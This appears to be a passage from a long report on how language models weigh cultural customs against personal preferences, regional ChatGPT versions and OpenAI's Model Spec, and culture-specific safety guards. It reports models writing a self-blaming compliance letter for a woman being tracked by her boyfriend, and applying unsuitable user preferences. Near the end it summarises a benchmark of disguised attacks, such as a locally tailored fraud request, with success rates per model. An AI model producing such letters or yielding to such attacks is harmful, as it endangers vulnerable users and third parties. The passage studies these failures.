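Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often, but even they followed the custom more than half the time in this comparison. The order of the models is more reliable than the percentages. GPT-5.4-mini's two figures are identical to the second decimal place, which may be an error, since another comparison in the paper gives its rate as 36% to 37%. Llama allowed the preference at least 74% of the time in a separate test of how demographic details affect the answer.

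Some models were much more likely to allow a personal preference to override custom when both people shared it. On the NormAd dilemmas, Llama allowed the preference in 35% of cases when only the actor wanted it, 37% when only the receiver did, and 75% when both did. Mistral kept to the custom even when both people wanted to drop it. If a Finnish host and his guest both preferred to wear towels in the sauna, where the custom is to wear nothing, a model that responded as Mistral did would tell them to take the towels off. It is hard to defend that advice as respectful to anyone.

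Rates for larger versions of the five open models differed from those for the small ones by less than five percentage points. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, had no consistent effect. After it, Llama allowed preferences much more often and Qwen slightly more often, while DeepSeek, OLMo and especially Mistral favoured the custom more. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may lead models to favour the individual, while training for appropriateness may lead them to favour the norm, but the developers' public descriptions of their training are too general to test this.

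### Which reasons and which countries get leeway

Models were most likely to excuse preferences about taste, style or identity (30%), followed by health, diet or safety (26%), direct communication (25%), and comfort or habit (18.5%). They would therefore be slightly more likely to excuse the employee in Bangkok if the reason given were "I value directness" rather than "I'm used to being direct".

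Models allowed preferences at about the same rate whether the reason was minor or important. They allowed 24.4% of low-stakes preferences, such as using whichever hand is free, and 23.5% of strong ones, such as those about health, safety or privacy. These categories are rough because Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by keyword. Still, a good adviser would surely be readier to excuse a guest from a dish that could make them ill than from one they find dull, and the models' choices don't show that pattern.

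By Borah and colleagues' summary measure, the country context shifted the models' decisions by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models gave slightly more leeway to younger people and women. The country figure is an average, but the models allowed 35% of preferences in the most permissive country and under 3% in the strictest.

Models treated norms as negotiable in Western and Latin American countries, and as binding in much of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Llama was most permissive about Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least permissive about Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Some societies do enforce their norms more strictly than others. The dilemmas also differ between countries, and may involve more religion or ritual in one country than in another.

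Stereotypes could produce the same pattern, though, and even much larger models are inaccurate about where norms are strict. Eriksson and colleagues collected estimates from models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and for the average situation these correlated with people's own ratings across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. If the pattern in PACT carries over to real advice, someone in Dhaka who wants to skip a custom will get less support than someone in Sydney with the same reason, and there will be little evidence to justify the difference.

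Models also allowed the preference less often when both people came from the same country than when the actor was a foreigner, presumably because a foreigner has more excuse for not knowing the custom.

### What people in five countries chose

PACT has no answer key, since either choice can be reasonable. To see what people would do, Borah and colleagues recruited 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. The participants made 4,098 judgments about 63 NormAd scenarios. For each scenario, they said what they would do as the actor and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

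| Country in the scenario | Would follow the custom | Think the custom is the appropriate choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | 66% | 69% | 80–81% |
| A nearby one | 75% | 78% | 89–91% |
| A distant one | 79% | 74% | 88–89% |

Agreement is the share of participants who chose the more popular option, so 50% would be an even split. People agreed least about their own country. In one scenario, a Brazilian host offers coffee late in the day. Of the Brazilians who judged it, 80% thought accepting was appropriate, but only 20% would have accepted. Percentages for single scenarios seem to be based on only a few answers each, so the averages in the table are much stronger evidence.

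Distance had opposite effects on people and models. People were most likely to follow local custom in a distant country, and did so more often than they thought appropriate, whereas models gave foreigners more leeway than locals. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the participants imagined themselves as the actor while the models judged someone else. People often forgive a visitor's mistake but take care not to make the same mistake abroad.

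Differences between the participants' countries didn't follow the usual contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures. Brazilians would have put their own preference first in 42% of cases, compared with 23% for Americans, although Brazil scores far lower on a standard index of individualism.

### Matching the majority but missing the disagreement

Borah and colleagues then gave the models the same two questions. GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority's choice most often overall, but a model could do well on this test by always recommending the custom, since people chose it in most cases. Qwen came close to always recommending it. It matched the majority well on personal choices but allowed the preference far less often than people did.

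A harder test is whether a model is less certain where people disagree. For scenario $i$, let $h_i$ be the share of people who follow the custom and $m_i$ the share of a model's answers that do so when it plays people of different countries, ages and genders. The two levels of agreement are

$$u_i = \max(h_i, 1-h_i), \qquad v_i = \max(m_i, 1-m_i)$$

If people split 60 to 40 on a custom, $u_i$ is 0.6. If a model gives the same answer in every role, $v_i$ is 1, and the model presents even a disputed custom as settled. In a model that tracked human disagreement, $u$ and $v$ would be strongly correlated, but the highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. A model that doesn't distinguish disputed customs from settled ones is unlikely to warn a user that many locals ignore a custom.

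The survey questions also changed how the models compared. Mistral almost never allowed a preference in the main benchmark, but it did so in about 42% of cases when asked what it would personally do. A model's respect for custom therefore depends partly on the wording of the question.

### Over-culturalising and over-personalising

A model over-culturalises when it enforces a general norm and ignores how much individuals vary. In a scenario about meeting for coffee in Canada, every participant would have asked directly whether the other person was busy, but the models allowed this only 20% of the time on average and otherwise recommended avoiding personal questions. Qwen, Llama and GPT-5.4-mini all chose the custom more often than the participants did.

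A model over-personalises when it follows a stated preference without considering the setting. OLMo tended to do this in the survey, though perhaps partly because of the order of the options. In a check on personal choices, it picked the local custom 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% when it came second.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer cases, from tests of models that keep a user's preferences in memory. One user liked a humorous tone, and a model writing to a bank for a loan on that user's behalf opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences it should have left out, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 53% and GPT-5.2 41%. An instruction to use only suitable preferences cut these rates to 13%, 14% and 22% respectively, while the models still applied about 85% of the suitable ones. The benchmark excludes cases that cultures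 might judge differently, so it tests professional formality, not national customs.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) found in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* that models often apply preferences they can identify as unsuitable. When Gemma-4-31B only had to decide whether each BenchPreS preference suited the task, it rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. When it had to write the message, a judging model rated the presence of those same preferences 9.4 out of 10.

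To find the cause, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leans towards using a preference:

$$s = \log p(\text{apply}) - \log p(\text{suppress})$$

A positive score means the model favours using the preference. Telling the model that it would also have to write an answer raised the scores of both suitable and unsuitable preferences, but the scores still separated the two groups about as well as before. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score therefore removed many unsuitable preferences and kept most of the suitable ones. In CultureLens, too, models often picked the right option and then wrote advice that didn't match it.

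The opposite errors in PACT and BenchPreS may come from a difference in whose preference is involved. In PACT, the preference belongs to a character in a story, and the model has to say what that character should do. In BenchPreS, it is a standing preference of the model's own user, and the model treats it almost as an order. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Placing a matching user profile just before a question made all 14 models tested more likely to agree when they shouldn't, by about 7 percentage points on average. If the employee in Bangkok had saved "I like to be direct" in the chatbot's settings, the message would probably be blunt even if that didn't suit the reader.

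### The case for the host's custom and the case for the individual

The argument for deferring to the host is partly that the host has more at stake. A visitor loses only a little comfort by removing their shoes, but a host has to put up with a guest who keeps them on in their home. The visitor also chose to come and often can't tell which customs matter most, so following them is safer. Participants in PACT's study seem to have reasoned this way about distant countries.

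One argument for following the user's preference is that customs are rarely unanimous. About a fifth of participants sided with the minority even on their own country's customs. The user also knows their own reasons and has to live with the result, while the model may be wrong about the custom or how strictly people apply it. Borah and colleagues warn that a model may reinforce conformity and social pressure if it puts norms first too often, and may neglect a person's obligations to others if it puts preferences first.

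The host's claim is strongest for short visits, small sacrifices and customs the host really cares about. It is much weaker for people who live under the custom. The employee in Bangkok isn't a guest, and may have good reasons to want the office to become more direct. The senior colleague would still lose face if corrected in front of others, so the employee's wish doesn't settle every detail of the message. A plain correction in private would respect most of what both want, but PACT accepts only two answers, so it can't give a model credit for suggesting this.

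*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes as a general rule that models should adapt freely to a user's preferences about style and tone, adapt on sensitive topics only with safeguards, and never adapt where the content could harm the user or third parties. This works well when the user is the only reader, but in a message to somebody else, the tone itself may cause harm, as it would in a blunt note to Bangkok.

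### Customs that burden one group

Some customs place much heavier demands on one group than on others. In another PACT dilemma, an American woman visiting a home in Afghanistan can cover her hair before going out with the family or wear only a loose scarf around her neck. PACT scores this choice the same way as the tip, but the custom restricts women, and ignoring it could be dangerous. A model should tell her plainly what people expect and what she risks. It can do so without suggesting that the expectation is fair or that she should agree with it.

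Following the user's stated wish doesn't always protect her either. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She asks for a letter that apologises for her refusal, takes all the blame and promises to comply. The researchers sent versions of the request to seven models in nine languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five wrote it in 30% of English replies, 64% of Hindi replies and 80% of Chinese replies.

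The prompts named no country, so the language was the only cultural cue. The five models declined much less often in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese than in the European languages, but cultural differences explain only part of this gap. The models declined more often in Hebrew than in English, and the size of the gap varied greatly between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined 84% of the English requests and 2% of the Chinese ones, while Llama 4 Maverick declined 89% of the English requests and 50% of the Chinese ones.

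In this case the user's stated wish and her partner's expectations both favour writing the letter, so a model that deferred to either would write it. The reason to decline is her own interest, which neither the wish nor the expectations reflect. Models often wrote the letter even when they recognised the problem. Of the letters written, 67% came in replies that called the boyfriend's behaviour controlling or something similar, though he would read only the letter.

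Making models less Western may bring in more of these customs. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave five older models World Values Survey questions and checked the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters, from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. Models with less Western answers were 2% to 4% more likely to violate these documents, mostly on gender and equality. Some agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is. The difference is small, and the less Western models also differed in other ways, so the study doesn't show that cultural variety itself causes the violations. The regional charters do show that a model can reject a statement like the one about husbands without relying on a purely Western standard.

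### Learning a custom from people's reactions

People often learn customs without anyone stating them, by noticing when others turn cold. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested whether models can do the same. They built 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, each of which works as follows:

1. The learner model gets a setting and a goal, but no norms. In one scenario it plays an orchard manager who wants a freight contract from a logistics director in New Zealand.
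2. A larger model plays the director. It knows the local norms, such as being direct about expectations despite the relaxed tone, and refuses the contract if the learner misses any of them. It must not explain why.
3. After a short conversation, a judging model scores the learner's behaviour as 1 if it met every norm, 0 if it met them only partly and −1 if it broke one.

Liu and colleagues compared the plain models with three additions. The first was a sentence of reasoning before each reply. The second was a memory in which the learner could update, at every turn, its estimate of what the other person believed and wanted. The third was a memory of general rules for future conversations, which the learner updated after each conversation by reviewing the transcript and its score. The table shows average scores.

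| Learner | Plain | Reasoning | Memory updated each turn | Memory updated after each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Only the memory updated after each conversation helped all six models. Reasoning significantly improved just one, and updating the memory at every turn made both Llama models worse, perhaps because they overgeneralized from single remarks. Most of the gain came by the second attempt. Scores were highest for New Zealand and lowest for China and Japan, where the models' defaults fitted worst and they had the most to learn.

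Part of the improvement came from practice on the same scenario, because the learner's notes on a repeated scenario always included those from its earlier attempts. On new scenarios, the stored rules still raised scores by 0.12 for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B. Gemma4-E4B also improved from −0.42 to −0.03 on 15 scenarios with invented norms, such as showing respect to children instead of elders, which it can't have learned in training. The smaller Gemma model inferred norms about as accurately as the larger one but scored lower, so part of its difficulty is probably in acting on the norms it infers. The two Qwen models don't show this gap.

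Learning is easier in the simulation than in real life. The learner sees a score after each conversation, whereas a real colleague might stop replying without explanation. The other character also enforces every norm without exception, so one refusal is good evidence of a rule. A real Thai manager who reacts badly to criticism may be following Thai etiquette or just having a bad day, and a model that records "Thais reject direct criticism" after one such meeting will put too much weight on culture with the next person it meets.

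The scoring also favors local custom. The learner has no preferences of its own, and it gets full marks only by meeting every norm. A chatbot trained this way might become very good at telling the employee in Bangkok how to fit in without getting any better at helping someone who has decided not to. Liu and colleagues could test this by giving the learner a preference that conflicts with one of the norms and scoring whether it can reach its goal while keeping both that preference and the other person's goodwill.

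## What regional versions of a model may change

The Dutch employee on secondment in Bangkok wants a frank appraisal of a colleague's work, but the company has told its assistant never to criticise named staff. That written rule decides the case, whatever the employee prefers or Thai custom requires. Companies write such rules for an office, but developers and governments also write them for whole countries. The result is a regional version, a model or product adapted to the language, law or norms of one country or region.

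### How a regional rule reaches the answer

A developer can build a regional rule into a product through further training, a system prompt or a filter. For example, a ministry might want its civil servants' chatbot never to criticise officials by name.

In further training, the developer gives the model many requests for criticism, paired with answers that leave out the names, until the model leaves them out without being told to. The rule is then built into the model and doesn't appear in the conversation. OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets this way because training a new model for each country would cost too much, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). Small adjustments in post-training can also help a model make better use of the local dialect samples in its original training data.

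A system prompt would state the rule in a sentence, which the ministry could rewrite in a minute. The model has to weigh that sentence against the rest of the conversation, so a persistent user may get it to break the rule. A filter is a separate program, sometimes a second model, that checks the request or the answer and blocks whatever breaks the rule. It leaves the original model unchanged.

These methods differ in how easily people can discover the rule. When a filter blocks an answer, the product can tell the user, and a company can publish its system prompt. An omission that comes from training is much harder to detect. The model writes a fluent answer without the officials' names, and nothing in the system records what it would have written otherwise. An outsider would need access to both the regional and global versions, and would have to ask each the same questions many times and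 compare the answers.

Training can also change behavior that the developer didn't intend to change. When Arif and colleagues trained Llama to correct false claims about customs, it became much less likely to go along with a host's personal request. Similarly, a model trained not to name officials might become less likely to name a negligent landlord. None of these methods is fully reliable, either. Albergotti points out that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can find ways to remove their restrictions.

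### How a ranking settles a clash

When instructions conflict, a model needs some way to decide which to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, sets out a "chain of command" with these levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age, for example.
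3. Developer instructions come from the company that builds a product on the model. (What most people call the system prompt usually belongs here.)
4. User instructions come from the person in the conversation.
5. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, lifts the guideline against swearing.

Quoted text, web pages and the output of other programs have no authority. The model gathers every instruction that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like a mistake.

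For the employee on secondment, the company's rule overrides the request for a frank appraisal, because the rule is a developer instruction and the request is a user instruction. OpenAI gives companies this latitude partly because it trusts that those which restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That is plausible for a shop's chatbot but much less so for an employer or a government, because the employee can't choose another office assistant and a citizen can't easily choose another government.

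The ranking doesn't settle how blunt the manager's note should be, because both norms come from one person in one message and so have equal authority. If the manager had asked for bluntness first and mentioned Thai etiquette in a second message, the later instruction would replace the earlier one wherever they conflict, and the note would be gentle. But the manager may have meant the second message as an addition. OpenAI tells the model to assume, when in doubt, that the earlier context still matters, so the model would again have to reconcile the two norms.

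When two root principles conflict, OpenAI tells the model to do nothing, which in the manager's case would mean writing no note. For misunderstandings about what a user wants, OpenAI recommends clarifying questions "as appropriate", which is the closest the ranking comes to a procedure for this case.

It also ranks only instructions, not factual claims. A user has the authority to ask for a blunt note, but the request doesn't make it true that Thais generally criticise each other directly. Under OpenAI's rules, instructions in a local guide that the model finds on the web have no authority, but the guide can still mislead the model, as false norms credited to a guide did in CultureLens.

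Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. Its *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training, is the final authority on how it wants its model Claude to behave. In the version that accompanied *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), companies that deploy Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not turn it against them. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so the employee in Bangkok would at least know to ask a human colleague.

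Anthropic wants Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and to be wary of erasing the differences between those traditions. That is a good attitude for writing to people in Amsterdam and Bangkok, but it doesn't determine how blunt the sentence about testing should be.

### OpenAI's rules on localization

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 includes a limit on localization in its list of "red-line principles". Localization must never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This limit is one of those that apply only to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Some of the others apply wherever anyone uses its models, including the bans on helping with persecution or mass surveillance and on using the models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

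A Thai version of ChatGPT could therefore soften its criticism by default if the existing default is only a guideline. A user who asked for bluntness should still get it, because a user's instruction outranks a guideline. OpenAI calls human rights "paramount", but the exception for legal compliance a few lines later sets no conditions on what kind of law counts, so a government can bring almost anything under it by passing a law.

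OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) allows localization to affect ChatGPT's language or tone, but not to change the substance or balance of the facts. If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it must indicate what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing that information. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds.

Suppose a user asks how many people attended a protest in a country where the law forbids publishing the figure. ChatGPT may reply in the local dialect and as politely as people there expect. It may also leave the figure out if it tells the user the law requires this, but it must not give a lower figure.

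The permission to omit facts is hard to reconcile with the promise of balance, because omissions change the balance of an answer even when ChatGPT discloses them. If the law lets ChatGPT report a prosecutor's case but not the defence, the user learns that something is missing but still reads only the prosecutor's case. In effect, OpenAI substitutes disclosure for balance where the law requires omissions. The February rules also don't cover cases where the law forbids disclosure, as some court orders do by banning any mention of themselves.

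A month later, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the company's pledge not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. It also defended the chain of command, arguing that if models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same reasoning could support regional versions, since it leaves more of the choices to the people who use or deploy the model.

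#### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The rules on localization appear to remain. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found no change to the red-line principles, which include the localization clause and its legal exception. The chain of command is also essentially the same, though Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on applicable law when explaining the purpose of root rules.

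One of several changes that matter for norm conflicts concerns preferences that a model infers from context. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, such a preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. So if the user with the Thai passport asks for a plain refusal, the model should not soften it because of the passport. Without such an instruction, the model may consider the passport, but it should weigh the risk of misreading it. If a matter is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

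The new guidance also covers text that someone other than the user will read. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. The principle concerns private information, but the manager's note raises a similar problem, because wording that suits the manager may embarrass someone in Bangkok.

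Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default of following relevant social norms. The default helps when only one set of norms is relevant, such as when a visitor asks how to behave at a Thai funeral. When a note is going to two offices with different norms, both sets are relevant, and the default doesn't determine which to follow. OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, so a regional version has even more room to change the tone.

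Objectivity remains a stronger default. Newsroom America reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. So the model shouldn't present the official view of a political question just because a user is in Abu Dhabi, but a company or government that builds its own product on the model can ask for that view outright.

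Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the rules describe intended behaviour, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 older models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behaviour, using other models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees although its developer wants it to be "rationally optimistic". Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the new Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

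### The Estonian and Emirati versions

The first example of localization in OpenAI's February post is a mild one, a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching approaches. It is part of ChatGPT Edu, the company's product for educational institutions. The post gives no results from the pilot.

Even a curriculum can create a norm conflict. A student in Tallinn preparing for a British exam may need a method that the Estonian syllabus doesn't use, and an AI tutor adapted to Estonia could mark the student's correct working as wrong. Such a conflict is fairly easy to resolve, because the student can name the exam and nobody has an interest in hiding the British method.

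On the same day as OpenAI's post, Albergotti reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. An unnamed person who had worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is one source's account of what the UAE wanted, and it doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed.

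G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Albergotti reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion and that the UAE might be important to raising it. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to accommodate the UAE, regardless of what it has promised.

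People in the UAE would still have the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to adapt it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and to tell users when this happens, according to Albergotti.

This division matters because OpenAI's strongest promises cover only the consumer product. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the principles on transparency and localization, but doesn't require them to. The principles could easily be optional for a version made for government offices or schools. The rule that the balance of facts must not change might then not apply to the very product that someone wanted to follow a political line.

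The red lines that cover every deployment would still apply, including the ban on large-scale manipulation. Whether a chatbot manipulates civil servants by giving them the monarchy's view probably depends on how it presents that view. Labeling a paragraph as the government's position is ordinary office work, but presenting the same paragraph as fact to staff who use the chatbot for research is much closer to manipulation.

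OpenAI's business in the Emirates has since grown. On 2 November 2026, Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi covering areas from permits to the investments of the state-owned fund Mubadala (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The agreements also cover schooling, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The state oil company ADNOC signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*).

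It is unclear whether the special version of ChatGPT is finished or in use. The agreements matter because a rule about what a model may say has greater consequences once the model helps process permits. An applicant who is refused may not know that a model helped make the decision, let alone which regional rules it followed.

### Chinese law and locally built models

A government can regulate every chatbot that the public in its territory uses, instead of negotiating with a developer. China did this with its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also prohibit content involving terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many other countries restrict as well.

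A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report it to the authorities. The law therefore affects the model's training, where omissions are hardest to detect. The measures include a general transparency provision but no duty like OpenAI's to mark each omission for the user. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there, so a Chinese company may run the same model under different rules abroad.

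A country can also build its own model. Albergotti notes that the UAE has tried for years to develop models that are proficient in Arabic and reflect its culture. One result is Jais, which a G42 company released in 2023 with Abu Dhabi's AI university and the American chip maker Cerebras. Its builders can choose the training text and the examples of good answers themselves, which OpenAI's partners can't do to the same extent.

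Building a model locally doesn't guarantee that it will follow local norms. The first Jais was trained on more than twice as much English text as Arabic, because far less Arabic text was available. In CCD-Bench, the Chinese models preferred Nordic advice, as did all the other models. A government that wants a model to follow its population's habits of politeness would need to test for those habits, wherever the model was built.

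### Advice for a relative abroad

Suppose a country bans the promotion of homosexuality, a hypothetical that Albergotti also uses. A woman there tells ChatGPT that her sister, who lives in Amsterdam, is about to marry another woman. She asks which documents her sister needs from home and wants help writing a short speech for the wedding. The ban applies to the woman asking but not to her sister, who can legally marry in the Netherlands.

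When OpenAI first published its rules in 2024, it told models to comply with applicable laws and acknowledged that this could be complicated. *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the developer's and user's jurisdictions as examples of what may matter, but doesn't mention the country of a third person whom the answer would help. OpenAI's later rules, Anthropic's rules and China's rules each settle part of the question.

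| Rule | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ranking, October 2025 | The user can't override a root rule against breaking the law | Whether advice about a legal marriage abroad breaks the law at home |
| OpenAI's localization post, February 2026 | ChatGPT must disclose what it leaves out and why | How much it should leave out |
| OpenAI's revised Spec, October 2026 | The model shouldn't assume that she shares her government's view | Whether the relevant social norms are those of her country or of the wedding |
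| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should tell her if it can't help | Which country's law should count, and for how much |
| China's measures, if she used a service there | The law covers the service she uses, wherever her sister lives | Whether this content falls under any of the prohibited categories |

Under the rules, the most important step depends on how someone interprets the ban. A birth certificate is the same document whoever the sister marries, so explaining how to order one hardly promotes anything. The speech is a closer case because it celebrates the marriage, although the guests will hear it in Amsterdam. A careful model could help with the certificate and apply the ban, if at all, only to the speech, while a filter that reacts to the topic would block both.

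Now suppose the sister wants to bring her wife home for a visit. The model could help most by warning of the legal risk. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information in ChatGPT, and it attaches the exception for legal compliance to localization, not to this promise, which favours giving the warning. But OpenAI also intends to obey local law, and a broad ban might cover the warning. Its public rules don't rank the two commitments. If the model treated them as root principles in conflict and did nothing, the couple might travel without knowing the danger.

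Disclosure does help here. If ChatGPT tells the woman that it has omitted information about same-sex marriage because of local law, she can ask her sister to look it up in Amsterdam. A vague refusal might lead her to conclude that no documents are needed. The wording also matters. Albergotti describes a possible message telling users that their request violates the law, which could frighten someone who has only asked about a certificate. A notice that the law restricts ChatGPT's answer would be just as honest without implying that she did something wrong.

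### Self-determination and human rights

The best argument for regional versions is that the global version isn't neutral either, since it has Nordic or Anglophone leanings that people in Thailand didn't choose. Few countries can build a frontier model, as OpenAI points out, so most have to adapt someone else's or accept its defaults. It is hard to see why a company in California should decide how a Thai school's AI tutor addresses a pupil, or whether an Estonian lesson follows the Estonian curriculum.

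A weakness of this argument is that it substitutes a government's wishes for its people's norms without showing that they match. People often disagree about their own country's customs, as the participants in PACT's study did. Governments also have little reason to ban a topic that nobody wants to discuss, so a ban is often evidence that people disagree about the norm behind it. The monarchy may have widespread support in the Emirates, but a chatbot instructed to express that support would not be evidence of it.

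The human rights objection doesn't depend on how many people agree. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", which fits the woman with the sister in Amsterdam almost exactly. On this view, a majority in her country may disapprove of the marriage and expect a chatbot to be discreet about it, but may not keep her from learning which documents her sister needs. OpenAI's exception for legal compliance has no such limit. It covers laws that silence a minority as well as laws on data protection, except for whatever the red lines on persecution and exclusion rule out.

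Defenders of the exception can reply that if OpenAI refused to obey local law, it might have to leave the country, and people there could end up with a worse service that omits more and discloses nothing. Albergotti also expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. Both points have some force where people can switch assistants, less where someone trusts the app already on her phone, and almost none where a ministry supplies the only assistant its civil servants may use.

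The case for local control is therefore strong for language, teaching methods and etiquette, because a user who wants something else, such as a blunter note from a model that has learned to be gentle, can usually ask for it and get it. The case is weak for facts, because a user can't ask for a fact the model has learned to leave out if nothing in the answer reveals that it exists. This is why the duty to disclose omissions would do the most good in government and school versions, where OpenAI only recommends it.

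## Safety filters written for one country

The filter a company uses to enforce a regional rule is often a guard model, a second model that applies a safety policy. Most guards treat each text as belonging to a single country, and many apply a policy written in English with no particular country in mind.

### What a guard model takes in and returns

A typical guard takes in a request, sometimes together with the main model's answer, and returns one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Developers usually train the guard on a policy that lists harm categories, such as violence or fraud. The word is based on a probability, and the product blocks the text if the probability of "unsafe" passes a threshold, commonly 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

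*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) points out that a chatbot can answer a sensitive question by setting out several views, while the guard protecting it can usually only allow or block. Some guards add a middle label such as "controversial", but the company using the guard then has to decide how to handle content that gets that label.

A translated safety policy still allows and forbids the same things as the original. Many people speak Mandarin in both Singapore and Taiwan, yet Chu and colleagues note that a prompt about same-sex marriage may need a different label in each. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a green hat, which implies an unfaithful spouse when given to a Chinese man but has positive associations in Saudi Arabia. Even an accurate translation of "Can I give him a green hat?"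 doesn't show where the recipient is from.

### Resisting attacks and noticing taboos

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots rather than guards, on 5,500 cases from ten countries. For each country, 450 cases are attacks, which are disguised requests for something harmful in the local context, such as a fraud that exploits South Korea's housing deposit system. The other 100 are ordinary requests that contain a locally offensive or illegal detail. For example, a Turkish user might mention in passing that they plan to throw away bread, which people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. Two native speakers per country chose the final cases, and a judging model scored the replies.

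| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Local sensitivities noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Of the ten leading models, Gemini detected the most sensitivities, but 43% of the attacks on it succeeded. Grok resisted more attacks but detected only a quarter of the sensitivities. Choi and colleagues conclude that a model that is good at one task isn't always good at the other, and that the two need separate scores.

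The examples support this better than the statistics do. Across all ten leading models, those that resisted attacks better also tended to notice more, with a correlation of −0.74 between attack success and noticing. Three open-weight models account for much of this correlation. Among the other seven, it was −0.27, which is not significant, but seven models are too few to rule out a link.

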